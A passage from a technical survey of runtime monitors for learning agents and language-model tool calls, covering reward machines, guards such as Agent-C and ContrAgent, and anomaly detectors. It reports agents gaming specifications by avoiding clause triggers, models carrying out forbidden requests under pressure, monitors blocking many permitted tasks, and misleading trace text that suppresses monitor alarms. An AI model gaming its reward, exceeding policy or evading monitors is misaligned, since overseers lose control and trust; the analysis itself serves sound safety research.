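None of these methods limits how often the monitor is wrong. The camera monitors that Hoxha and colleagues developed in 2026 do, using conformal prediction, but they need much richer training data. Each recorded run pairs the images with the true state of the scene, such as the distance to a pedestrian, so the network learns to estimate these values directly instead of inferring propositions from a verdict. Because the formulas refer only to the past, as in "the car has kept its distance for the last 50 steps", the monitor never has to forecast, and all the uncertainty comes from estimating the state from the images.

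Operators often change specifications, so Hoxha and colleagues looked for a set of numbers that the network can learn to predict once and use for many formulas. One choice is the value of every predicate at every step in the longest window, which is 3 × 51 = 153 numbers for three predicates and a window that reaches back 50 steps. If the operator needs only "always" and "eventually" over two fixed windows, combined with "and" and "or", the network can instead predict the robustness of "always" and "eventually" for each predicate over each window, which is 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 numbers. Hoxha and colleagues call this set the semantic basis and prove that no set carrying less information would work for every formula of this kind, as long as the calculation of a formula's robustness from the numbers never reverses or magnifies a change in them.

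That condition also makes the guarantee reusable. Suppose the network predicts a robustness of 0.6 for "always clear" and 0.3 for "eventually slow", and calibration shows that on at least 95 percent of runs, neither prediction is too high by more than 0.2. The lower bounds are then 0.4 and 0.1, so the combined formula has a lower bound of 0.1 if the parts are joined by "and", or 0.4 if they are joined by "or". Neither operation increases the error, so the same margin of 0.2 holds for every formula built from these parts with "and" and "or".

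The second monitor predicts only the current value of each predicate and stores the predictions as the run proceeds. This is easier to learn because the network needs only the present scene. But the monitor applies the margin to each prediction before taking the minimum or maximum over the window, which makes the bounds too conservative for long windows. On a simulated pedestrian crossing, the second monitor gave tighter bounds for short windows, while the semantic basis gave bounds up to four times tighter for long ones. Both achieved the guaranteed coverage on real driving data from Waymo.

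In embedding temporal logic, a proposition tests the distance between embeddings, the vectors of numbers that a network computes from images, and uses no named physical quantities. "At the goal" could mean that the embedding of the current image is close enough to that of a photograph of the goal. This suits places that are easy to photograph but hard to describe with measurements. Hoxha and colleagues note that this approach learns its distance thresholds and does not certify coverage. A threshold that is slightly too large would make the monitor report the goal early and count "safe until goal" as satisfied before the robot arrived.

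For monitors trained on sequence labels, a developer could guarantee a limit on the share of missed violations without any image labels. As with the LSTM forecasts, the developer would calibrate only on sequences that violate the formula, here using the probability that the monitor assigns to "satisfied".

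## Giving a learning agent the monitor's state as memory

A monitor can also help train an agent. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy to earn more, and a monitor can supply the rewards for a temporal formula. The agent then has to remember what it has done, because the same position can earn different rewards depending on the steps before it. This memory can be the monitor's state, added to the agent's input, or the hidden state of a recurrent network, which has to learn what to store.

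### One square, two correct moves

Suppose a robot must "visit A, then B, and never C" in a corridor of four squares, which are B, start, A and C from left to right. The episode ends when the robot succeeds or steps on C. The shortest solution is to move right to A, left to the start square, and left again to B. So the correct move on the start square is "right" the first time and "left" the second.

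A policy whose only input is the position can't distinguish the two visits. If it always moves the robot right from the start square, the robot goes back and forth between that square and A forever. If it chooses the direction there by coin toss, the robot eventually succeeds but takes seven moves on average.

The monitor for this formula has four states: "A still to come", "B still to come", "satisfied" and "violated". An agent that receives the monitor's state along with its position can learn to go right in the first state and left in the second. A recurrent network receives only the position, so it has to learn to remember the visit to A and to act on that memory. It has to learn both from the same reward, which arrives only if the robot happens to visit A and then B.

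Standard reinforcement learning algorithms assume the Markov property, meaning that the reward depends only on the current state and action. A reward machine restores this property for a temporal task. *RM-VLM* (2026) defines a reward machine as an automaton that reads the propositions at each step and gives a reward on each transition. The agent learns a policy over pairs of environment state and machine state. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) gives the example of a miner who finds equipment and then reaches the market, receiving a reward of 1.1 for platinum or 1 for gold. The market square looks the same in both cases, but the machine is in a different state.

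Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, prove that an agent with the monitor's state in its input needs no other memory to act optimally. They also build quantitative monitors, which give a reward at every step according to how nearly the formula is satisfied. On Acrobot, where the agent must swing a two-link pendulum upwards, agents completed 94.8 percent of the task on average with a quantitative monitor and 4.8 percent with a true-or-false one. The gain was much smaller in most of the other eleven environments, and on Frozen Lake the true-or-false monitor did better, by 62.2 percent to 59.0 percent. Quantitative monitors also keep running minima and maxima in registers, but the paper's definition of the agent's state omits them. Two runs could therefore look identical to the agent and still receive different rewards, so the proof seems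 to hold for quantitative monitors only if the agent's input also includes the registers.

### Hiding the monitor's state

Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, tested the effect of hiding the monitor's state from the agent. Their agent moves on a grid of letters and must visit A, B, C and D in that order. Visiting a letter out of order fails the episode, so whether an agent next to C should step onto it depends on whether it has already visited A and B.

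Two agents saw the monitor's state, and both reached a success rate of 100 percent within 1,000 episodes. One was rewarded only for verdicts, while the other also earned a bonus whenever the monitor's state changed. A third agent, from an earlier framework called RMLGym, did not see the monitor's state and never learned the task reliably.

The size of this difference is hard to interpret because the agents explored at different rates. The RMLGym agent started with 75 percent random moves and repeatedly multiplied this share by 0.999. The other two started with 40 percent and multiplied by 0.99. If the reduction happens once per episode, the RMLGym agent was still making about 28 percent of its moves at random after 1,000 episodes, and the others almost none. The success rates come from the training episodes, so random moves onto the wrong letter would make even a good policy look unreliable.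 Still, the researchers chose the RMLGym settings by searching for the best ones, and the argument from the corridor applies here too, so the hidden state surely mattered. But all three agents used a lookup table and none was recurrent. The experiment therefore shows that the task needs memory, but it doesn't compare the monitor's state with a recurrent network as ways to provide it.

### A recurrent network shaped like the formula

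An older experiment does include recurrent agents. In *Encoding formulas as deep networks*, Kuo, Katz and Barbu (2020) wanted an agent that could follow formulas it had never seen. Their network has one GRU for each operator and proposition in the formula, connected as the formula's parts are. Every "until" uses the same weights in every formula, so the trained GRUs can be reassembled for a new formula. The layout is similar to that of RuleRunner's network, but the weights are learned. An automaton determines the rewards, and the agent never sees the automaton's state.

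Kuo and colleagues compared this agent with three others: a standard recurrent agent that did not receive the formula, a recurrent agent that received it as a flat vector of 32 numbers, and a version of their own network without recurrence. In the Symbol task, the agent writes a string of 15 symbols that must satisfy the formula. In the Craft task, it moves and carries objects in a small Minecraft-like world. The training formulas had up to 10 operators and propositions in total. The table gives success rates on new formulas, some of the same length and some about twice as long.

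| Agent | Symbol, 1–10 elements | Symbol, 15–20 | Craft, 1–10 | Craft, 15–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured like the formula | 90% | 39% | 67% | 57% |
| Formula as a flat vector | 74% | 23% | 59% | 31% |
| No formula | 15% | 12% | 48% | 31% |
| Structured, no recurrence | 1% | 4% | 31% | 19% |

The agent without the formula isn't given its task, so its low scores are not evidence against recurrent networks. Its 48 percent on Craft mainly shows that many of the Craft formulas were easy. The flat-vector agent is a fairer comparison, and it trailed the structured network by 8 to 26 percentage points. Some of that gap may be noise between sets of formulas, since the flat-vector agent scored 74 percent on new Symbol formulas but 65 percent on its training formulas.

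Kuo and colleagues did not test an agent that sees the automaton's state. Such an agent would probably do well on any one formula, but what it learned would not carry over to new formulas, because state 3 of one automaton is unrelated to state 3 of another. The structured network avoids this problem because "until" means the same thing in every formula.

### Tasks with deadlines

STL formulas contain time limits, so an agent also has to remember how much time has passed. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) tracks this time using an automaton with a clock, and gives the agent the active automaton states and their clock readings. These agents satisfied long formulas more often than agents that used robustness as the reward.

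Meng, Chen and Fan (2025) introduce temporally grounded policy optimization (TGPO), which picks a definite time for each subgoal, such as "reach A at step 35 and B at step 120". It then adds the number of subgoals reached, a clock and flags for unbroken constraints to the agent's input. They tested it on ten STL formulas in each of five simulated environments, against five baselines that included a recurrent policy. The best version of TGPO succeeded in 87.5 percent of cases with a simple moving point, 86.5 percent with a quadrotor and 61.6 percent with a four-legged robot. Most of the baselines stayed below 10 percent with the quadrotor and the four-legged robot. The recurrent policy was a strong baseline on simple point tasks of up to 100 steps, but its success rate fell sharply on longer ones. It was also the slowest to train, taking two to six times as long as TGPO.

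However, the recurrent policy's only reward was the robustness of the whole run, while TGPO was also rewarded for approaching and reaching each subgoal. Meng and colleagues varied TGPO's inputs and rewards separately on the moving point, and the results show how much these extra rewards matter.

| Added to the agent's input | Reward | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Clock and flags | Robustness only | 11.7% |
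| Clock and flags | Robustness, distance to subgoal, penalties | 84.6% |
| Clock | Robustness, distance to subgoal, penalties | 47.5% |
| Nothing | Robustness, distance to subgoal, penalties | 11.4% |

When TGPO was trained with the recurrent policy's reward, its memory was almost useless. We therefore can't tell from the main comparison whether the recurrent policy failed to remember or had too little feedback to learn from. Training a recurrent policy with TGPO's rewards would have settled this.

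*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) reports an even clearer case, in which every agent had the unfinished part of the formula in its input. The agents had to visit several colours on a grid in order. Agents rewarded only for satisfying the formula failed in all 28 runs, even with up to two million episodes. Agents also rewarded for getting closer to satisfying it succeeded in all 28.

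*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) compares the two kinds of memory more directly, because neither agent receives the formula. One agent learns an automaton from experience, as a differentiable layer like those in the previous section, and adds the automaton's state to the policy's input. The other uses a recurrent network. The automaton agent generally received more reward, especially on tasks that included "always avoid". But its automaton is trained separately to predict rewards, and the recurrent baseline apparently had no such training. Testing an LSTM trained to predict the same rewards would show whether the automaton itself explains the higher reward.

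### Actor-Predictor: a forecast in place of the automaton

Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, give a recurrent network this kind of extra training. Their predictor estimates the probability that the agent will satisfy the formula, given the run so far, so it is a forecasting monitor like those in the earlier sections. A second network, the actor, chooses the action from the current state and the predictor's features (the values in the predictor's second-to-last layer).

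Training alternates between the predictor and the actor. The agent completes a batch of runs, and a checker records when each run satisfied the formula. The predictor trains on runs cut off at a random step, each labelled by whether the run satisfied the formula after the cut. The actor trains on the reward for the whole run, compared with the batch average. The predictor is a Mamba network, a recent recurrent design in which the current input controls how the memory changes.

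The features can replace the automaton's state under a condition that Brozovich and colleagues call distinguishability. In any given environment state, the probabilities of later success from any two different automaton states must differ by more than 4ε, where ε is the predictor's largest error. Two runs that end in the same environment state are then in the same automaton state exactly when their predictions differ by at most 2ε.

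In the corridor, suppose the robot on the start square eventually succeeds with probability 0.3 if A is still to come and 0.6 if only B remains. With ε = 0.05, the predictions lie between 0.25 and 0.35 in the first case and between 0.55 and 0.65 in the second. Predictions for two runs in the same automaton state differ by at most 0.1, and those for runs in different states differ by at least 0.2, so the prediction determines the state.

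This condition is strong. Early in training the agent hardly ever succeeds, so all the probabilities are close to zero and too similar to tell the automaton's states apart. Symmetric tasks can also violate the condition. If a robot must visit A and B in either order and is halfway between them, its chance of success may be the same whether it has visited only A or only B, but the direction it needs to go is different. The condition also becomes harder to meet as the automaton grows. With 137 states, the probabilities have to fit between 0 and 1 with gaps of more than 4ε, so ε must be below 0.002. Even when the condition holds, the theorem shows only that the features are enough for an optimal policy to exist, and training may not find it.

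In practice, the features seem to contain more than the theorem requires. Brozovich and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read the automaton's state from the predictor's hidden state. On two tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, the classifier was right 99.6 percent of the time. In one of these tasks, the robot can visit two landmarks in either order, and this kind of symmetry could break the condition.

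On that task, the robot had to keep visiting a blue and a purple landmark, go to yellow at some point after any visit to orange, and avoid both a red landmark and a second robot. Actor-Predictor reached an average reward of 0.0905. The automaton-based methods CyclER and LCER, which see the true automaton state, reached 0.0724 and 0.0566. The lead over CyclER (0.018) is smaller than CyclER's reported spread (±0.0216), and each method had only five runs, so this is fairly weak evidence that Actor-Predictor performs better. Actor-Predictor was also the slowest to converge. The methods also used different training algorithms. The most useful baseline would have been an actor trained like Actor-Predictor's but given the true automaton state.

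### A task that requires counting

Actor-Predictor's most striking result is on a task called aⁿbⁿ, in which the agent has to complete errand *a* n times and then errand *b* n times. A finite automaton can't track this for every n, because it would need a separate state for each count. In the experiment, each errand is a trip to one corner of a 10 × 10 grid and then to another, and an episode lasts 400 steps.

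| Method | Average n |
|---|---|
| Actor-Predictor | 7.37 |
| CyclER, with an automaton that counts to 15 | 2.0 |
| GRPO, a Mamba actor without a predictor | 1.0 |
| PPO, a Mamba actor without a predictor | 0.98 |

Four of the five Actor-Predictor runs reached n = 9, and the fifth stayed at n = 1.

CyclER's automaton could count to 15, which was enough for every possible episode. Each errand takes at least 18 moves, so one *a* and one *b* take at least 36, and no agent can exceed n = 11 in 400 steps. The limits of finite automata therefore don't explain CyclER's low score, which must have another cause, such as too little exploration.

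Actor-Predictor's lead over GRPO probably comes more from its reward weighting than from the predictor. Actor-Predictor trains on exp(βR) instead of the reward R, with β = 10. A run with n = 2 therefore counts about 22,000 times as much as a run with n = 1, which pushes the agent towards rare successes. With β = 1, the ratio is 2.7, and Actor-Predictor's average fell to 1.0, the same as GRPO's. The paper lists no such weighting for GRPO. Training GRPO with the same weighting and β = 10 would show whether the predictor adds anything on this task.

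The checker that scores the runs also has to count the errands. It needs only a counter and a flag for whether *b* has begun. The agent could have received these two values as memory. The Runtime Monitoring Language can express this counting pattern, and Donnelly and colleagues give a formula for it.

Brozovich and colleagues also replaced Mamba with an LSTM. On a second task with the four-legged robot, the LSTM's average reward was 0.0458, close to Mamba's 0.0464. An ordinary recurrent network can therefore supply the memory for an LTL task if it learns from a forecasting task. On aⁿbⁿ the LSTM averaged only 0.20, but it mostly failed even at n = 1, so this result doesn't show that it is bad at counting.

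### Satisfying a formula by avoiding its condition

An agent can also earn the full reward without ever carrying out the response a clause requires. "Whenever the alarm sounds, eventually return to base" is true of every run in which the alarm never sounds, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. Sometimes the designer wants this, since avoiding alarms may be better than responding to them. But it gives no evidence of what the agent will do when an alarm does sound. An agent that uses the monitor's state as memory may be especially unprepared, because it has had little training in the monitor state that follows an alarm.

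Bacchiani audits this problem by testing whether a clause mattered in a successful run. The test makes the required response impossible and evaluates the same run again. If the run still satisfies the formula, the clause was idle. In one version of Frozen Lake, the agent must reach a goal, avoid holes, and visit a "reset" square at some point after any visit to an "act" square. One eight-move route passes through "act" and then "reset", another avoids "act", and both earn the same reward.

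Bacchiani trained 50 agents with each type of reward. Agents rewarded only for satisfying the formula tended to leave the reset clause idle, and in 44 of the 50 runs they did so more than comparable agents did on average. Agents that also earned rewards for getting closer to satisfaction tended to use the clause more than comparable agents. The type of reward can therefore change what an agent learns about a clause even if every agent succeeds. In a taxi task, every agent avoided the situation that would have required a maintenance visit, so their perfect scores don't show whether they would make one.

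Bacchiani proves that weakening a clause, retraining, and comparing the policies can be a misleading test of whether the clause influenced training. Any policy that always satisfies the full formula also satisfies the weaker one, so both rounds of training can end with the same policy, and any difference may be due to chance. The problem is common. Of the 4,526 places where a clause could be weakened in 173 published specifications, only 631 passed even the basic checks for a valid test.

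A more practical remedy, which Bacchiani also recommends, is to add test scenarios that force the condition to occur. This would suit Brozovich and colleagues' four-legged robot. The robot doesn't have to visit yellow unless it has entered orange, so it can earn its full reward by avoiding orange, and the average rewards don't show whether it ever went there.

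## Monitoring the tool calls of language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, which are functions such as "look up an order" or "send a payment". The model writes the tool's name and arguments, a program runs the call, and the result is added to the model's input. The trace is therefore a list of calls with their arguments and results. A monitor can read a payment and its amount directly from the call, without an image classifier. It can also check a call before the program runs it, so it can stop a forbidden payment instead of only reporting it.

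The rule "never send a payment before the customer is verified" becomes "(no payment until verified) or always no payment" in LTLf. The second half is needed because "until" requires the verification to happen at some point, and a run without any payment should not fail. The automaton has the same three states as the one for "safe until goal", but a run that ends in "undecided" satisfies the rule.

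The table shows two versions of the rule applied to one run. The simple version requires only that some customer has been verified, while the stricter version requires that the customer receiving the payment has been verified.

| Step | Call | Result | Simple rule | Rule for each customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find customer by email | not found | unknown | unknown |
| 2 | Find customer by email | customer 17 | satisfied | unknown |
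| 3 | Look up order 88 | belongs to customer 17 | satisfied | unknown |
| 4 | Pay $40 to customer 17 | paid | satisfied | unknown |
| 5 | Pay $25 to customer 23 | not yet run | satisfied | violated |

At step 1 the agent calls the right tool, but the lookup fails, so "verified" has to depend on the result as well as the call. At step 5 the simple rule permits a payment to someone the agent never verified, because that rule's verdict became final at step 2. The stricter rule blocks this payment. It is a first-order formula, meaning it is a statement about every customer, and a monitor can check it by keeping a list of verified customers. The stricter rule's verdict is "unknown" until step 5, as it is for any safety property the run has not yet violated.

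### Agent-C: checking a call before it runs

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces temporal rules on an agent's tool calls. A developer writes the rules with operators such as "before" and "after", and Agent-C translates them into first-order logic. Under one rule, the agent may read an order only after it has successfully searched for the customer by email, and only if the order belongs to that customer. The trace does not always show who owns an order, so the developer also supplies small read-only functions that look up such facts.

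The model writes the name of a tool and then its arguments, and Agent-C checks that each argument has the right type. Once the call is complete, Agent-C adds it to the trace and uses a solver to check whether any continuation could still satisfy all the rules. This test separates "violated" from the other two verdicts. If the solver finds no such continuation, or runs out of time, Agent-C discards the call and the model tries again. After a set number of failures, Agent-C adds a message about the likely reasons to the model's input.

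With an open-weight model, Agent-C can rewind the text to just before the tool's name. Commercial providers do not give the access this requires, so Agent-C has to prompt their models again from the start. On retail tasks with the small model Qwen3-8B, rewinding gave 42.1 percent task success, compared with 36.5 percent for prompting again, and used 40 percent fewer output tokens.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. They compared it with an unrestricted agent and two other safeguards, AgentSpec and DynaGuard. AgentSpec checks hand-written rules, and DynaGuard is a second language model that judges each call against the written policy. In the table, "policy" is the share of tasks on which the agent broke no rule, and "success" is the share on which it also completed the task.

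| Model | Safeguard | Retail: policy | Retail: success | Airline: policy | Airline: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | none | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
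| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | none | 91.9% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 42.8% |

The 100 percent scores were almost guaranteed, since the researchers scored the agents on the same policies that Agent-C enforces. The scores show that the software works, but they could not show whether someone had translated a policy into the wrong formula.

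The success scores are more informative, although the definition of success favours Agent-C. The unrestricted Qwen3-32B agent broke the policy on 62 percent of retail tasks, and none of those could count as a success, even if the agent served the customer well. Part of the gain may therefore come from tasks that the agent would have completed anyway, but in a forbidden order. For the two commercial models, the gains are between 1.5 and 4.8 percentage points, so enforcement did not lower their success scores. AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C on airline tasks with Qwen3-32B.

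In another 17 retail scenarios, the simulated customer pressed for something the policy forbids. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the forbidden request in 29 percent of them without Agent-C and in none with it. Agent-C's main drawback is that it makes tasks take longer. With Qwen3-32B, a task took 480 seconds on average under Agent-C, 409 under AgentSpec and 333 with no safeguard.

### Contracts compiled into automata

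A solver isn't necessary if every part of the rule is a simple test on the current call and a few counters. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, which uses LTLf and the automata of the earlier sections. Each rule is a contract with an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee about the agent. For example, the assumption may be that a policy service supplies valid refund limits, and the guarantee that the agent stays within them. If the service fails, the monitor can report a broken assumption instead of a violation by the agent.

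Some guarantees require a later action, such as "after every refund, send a confirmation". An unfinished run cannot violate such a guarantee because the agent could still act, so the contract stays pending after a refund until the confirmation is sent. When the session is about to end, ContrAgent reminds the agent of any pending actions, and the contract fails if the agent does not take them.

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. In SOPBench, an agent must follow written procedures in seven kinds of service, including banking and libraries. Some tasks are permitted and others are forbidden.

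| Condition | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks prevented | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

The prompt and the second model prevent most forbidden tasks, but they also stop many permitted ones, and they stop more as the procedure gets longer. With ten or more constraints, the prompted agent completed 18 percent of permitted tasks. With a weaker agent, prompting prevented 45 percent of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still prevented 98 percent. Each ContrAgent check took about a tenth of a millisecond.

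The same contracts did less well on recorded runs from 23 models. They wrongly flagged fewer than 1 percent of safe runs for 19 of the models, but caught only about 75 percent of unsafe runs overall, and 55 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Correcting the most influential proposition in every run raised the overall detection rate by only 0.3 percentage points. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the remaining misses come from requirements that no contract covers. A formal monitor can therefore apply its contracts correctly and still miss a quarter of unsafe runs. Two of the three researchers are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for ContrAgent, so independent replication would be useful.

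Blocking unsafe calls also does not guarantee that an agent completes its task safely and correctly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and highlights one on τ-bench in which a safeguard blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. These results are much worse than those for Agent-C and ContrAgent. The quality of the rules and of the feedback after a block may explain the difference, but nobody has compared them directly. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of most findings in the field as very low.

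### What the trace has to record

A rule about approvals is useful only if the trace contains approvals. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis et al., 2026) tested this by replaying recorded runs through MonPoly, an existing monitor for metric first-order temporal logic, which can refer to particular payees and orders and put time limits on events. The runs came from published security benchmarks, in which an attacker tries to steer an agent into a harmful series of calls.

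They began with five general rules requiring approval before a risky action, covering deletions, disabled protections, payments, data sent outside and changes to devices. The rules flagged 71.8 percent of the 483 attacks in the STAC benchmark and 70.1 percent of the 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs (29.3 percent), which is far too many for automatic blocking.

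The AgentDojo runs contain no approvals because the user gives one instruction at the start and never speaks again. Every risky action therefore breaks the rule requiring approval, and a list of forbidden keywords would have given the same verdicts. In τ-bench, where the policy tells agents to ask first, 52.5 percent of 1,980 recorded runs contain a user's approval before a call that changes data. But τ-bench does not label attacks, so Kekatos and colleagues could not measure detection there.

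When the trace contains useful history, a temporal-logic rule can refer to it. For AgentDojo's banking tasks, the researchers replaced the general payment rule with one that flags a payment only if the payee never appeared in earlier account data. The table shows the effect of this change and the results of a test in which they added misleading text to the trace to make an unknown payee look familiar.

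| Rule flags | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Alarms removed by misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every payment | 79.2% | 44.0% | not applicable |
| Payments to a payee not seen before | 70.0% | 24.0% | 94% |
| Payments to a payee not returned by the agent's own lookup | 70.0% | 24.0% | 0% |

The third column is based on only 25 harmless banking runs, in which false alarms fell from 11 to 6. Across all the models in AgentDojo, however, the new rule removed 75 false alarms from 700 harmless runs and added none. The last two rules give the same results on the original traces and differ only in the tampering test. The third rule resists this kind of tampering because text that merely resembles account data is not the result of a lookup, but it would not protect against an attacker who controlled the account database.

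Kekatos and colleagues conclude that a formal monitor's value depends as much on what the trace records as on what the logic can express. None of the benchmarks records clock times, for instance, so a rule such as "consent within the last 24 hours" cannot be tested on them. The researchers propose recording twelve fields for every event, including the time, the data source, an approval number and the state before and after the call.

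ContrAgent's results on AgentDojo support this conclusion. Xiao and colleagues replayed runs from 22 models and reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0 to 5.3 percent, stopping about 71 percent of the attacks that had succeeded. This is close to the 70.1 percent that the five general rules flagged for GPT-4o, but ContrAgent's false-positive rate was only 0.8 percent. ContrAgent had much better information, because Xiao and colleagues took each task's legitimate recipients from the benchmark's reference solutions, and an operator with real customers would rarely have such a list.

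### ProbGuard: estimating the chance of staying safe

The monitors described so far react when a call would break a rule. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) is designed to warn earlier by learning how an agent usually behaves. An expert first chooses a few propositions, such as "stove on" and "agent in kitchen", and each combination of truth values becomes a state. ProbGuard then counts how often recorded runs move from one state to another and uses these counts to build a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. During a run, ProbGuard calculates the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state, and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold.

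The payment rule gives a chain with three states: "not verified", "verified" and "violated". Suppose that in 30 recorded runs, the agent made 120 moves from "not verified". It stayed there 90 times, verified the customer 24 times and paid too early 6 times. The probabilities are 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05. Once the customer is verified the rule can no longer fail, so the probability p of staying safe from "not verified" satisfies

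p = 0.75 · p + 0.2 · 1 + 0.05 · 0

which gives p = 0.2/0.25 = 0.8. ProbGuard normally adds 1 to the count of every possible move, so that a move absent from the records does not look impossible. This changes the result to 25/32, or about 0.78.

This monitor would never warn before the violation with a threshold of 0.7, and would warn at the start of every run with a threshold of 0.9. The chain is too coarse, because p is the same at every step until the customer is verified. Suppose the expert adds a state for "refund requested, not verified", and 10 of the 30 runs pass through it, including all 6 that end in a violation. The probability of staying safe from the new state is 4/10 = 0.4 (without the added counts), so the monitor with a threshold of 0.7 now warns when the customer requests the refund. ProbGuard depends on the expert to include this event, whereas a recurrent network would have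 to learn that it matters.

Wang and colleagues first tested their monitor on a simulated car whose software combines neural networks with hand-written rules. They did not test payment agents. They learned each chain from 30 runs. At the lowest threshold, 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms, and its average warning in seven scenarios came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation. In three of the seven, the average was less than a second. Raising the threshold to 0.5 produced a false-alarm rate of 75 percent. At 0.7, the longest warning increased to 38.66 seconds, but the monitor raised an alarm on every safe run.

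The second test used the language model GPT-4o-mini as a household agent. Without a monitor, 40.6 percent of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 59.4 percent of tasks. When ProbGuard stopped the agent at a threshold of 0.9, 2.6 percent of runs were unsafe, but the agent completed 10.4 percent of tasks. When ProbGuard instead added a warning to the agent's prompt, 14.1 percent of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 47.7 percent of tasks. Because predictions are often wrong about individual runs, it is usually better to warn the agent and let it continue.

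For household agents, ProbGuard can calculate the probabilities in advance, and each check then takes less than 50 milliseconds. A formal guarantee on the estimates would have needed at least 530 runs per household task instead of 30. That guarantee would cover only errors from limited data, not errors from choosing states that leave out something important.

### Recurrent monitors that learn what is normal

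A recurrent monitor can also work without a rule, by learning what ordinary runs look like and raising an alarm when a run is too different. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) does this with a GRU autoencoder. One GRU compresses the agent's planned steps into 128 numbers, and a second GRU tries to reconstruct the steps from those numbers. Because the autoencoder trains only on good plans, it should reconstruct unusual ones poorly. Training also places each task's description close to its own plan and far from other plans, so that the monitor can recognise a sensible plan for the wrong task.

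Advani trained the model on 5,752 good plans and tested it on another 1,000 good plans and 836 that GPT-5 had corrupted by inserting one to three wrong steps. The model flagged 91 percent of the corrupted plans, and 94 percent of its alarms were correct, which implies about 49 false alarms on the 1,000 good plans, or 5 percent. It took 32 milliseconds per plan on a graphics processor and 161 on an ordinary processor, compared with 557 to 892 for language models on the same task. The best of those language models, Gemini Flash 1.5, was slightly more accurate than Advani's model.

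The model also flagged 86 percent of 3,802 failures from a security benchmark and 92 percent of 184 failures from multi-agent systems. But neither set contained good runs, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100 percent. The model may have flagged many of these runs simply because they came from unfamiliar sources. Its F1 score also fell from 0.96 on plans of two to five steps to 0.87 on plans of eleven or more. The corruption only inserted steps, so the test gives little evidence of whether the model would catch an agent that skips one, such as the verification before a payment.

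Trajectory Guard scores a whole plan. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes a monitor that needs less computation and gives a score after every step. It uses an echo-state network, a recurrent layer with fixed random weights. Training fits only a linear output layer, which predicts measurements of the agent's next step, such as its text, choice of tool and response time. The monitor treats a large prediction error as a sign of possible failure.

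The monitor can detect small errors if they persist. At each step it adds the standardised error to a running total, subtracts a fixed allowance, and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative. If the error is 1.0 at every step and the allowance is 0.5, the total grows by 0.5 per step and passes a threshold of 2 at the fifth step. A single error of 1.0 would not reach the threshold. The monitor keeps separate totals for different kinds of measurement and raises an alarm when any of them is too high.

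Dubey compared the random network with trained GRU and LSTM networks on simulated measurements. The random network caught 71 percent of failures, with false alarms on 4.4 percent of healthy runs. A GRU with the same running totals did better than the random network, so most of the benefit comes from the alarm rule. The random layer mainly saves training time, since fitting the linear layer takes 1.7 seconds, compared with 68 for training a GRU.

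On real agents, the results varied widely with the type of failure. Across nine sets of runs, the monitor caught 48 to 100 percent of agents stuck in a loop but at most 20 percent of those given the wrong document. It needs several steps to accumulate evidence, and many failures are shorter than that. On an outside benchmark where 61 percent of failures ended within three steps, it caught only 4.8 percent of all failures at a threshold meant to allow 5 percent false alarms. It also has to be recalibrated for each agent. After calibration on one language model, it raised false alarms on 75 percent of another model's healthy runs and ranked runs no better than chance. The calculation takes less than a millisecond per step.

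### Why these figures do not give a ranking

Logic monitors detect violations of stated rules, whereas recurrent monitors detect departures from the runs they were trained on. If most recorded agents skip verifying the customer, a recurrent monitor trained on those runs will classify the omission as normal, but the automaton will flag every case. If an agent verifies the customer, pays correctly and then repeats the same lookup forty times, the recurrent monitor should raise an alarm, although the agent has broken no payment rule. Agent-C's 100 percent is therefore the share of runs that obeyed its stated rules, and Trajectory Guard's 91 percent is the share of artificially altered plans that it detected. The false-alarm rates also measure different things, since an alarm on an unusual but permitted run is a mistake only if the operator wanted a rule enforced.

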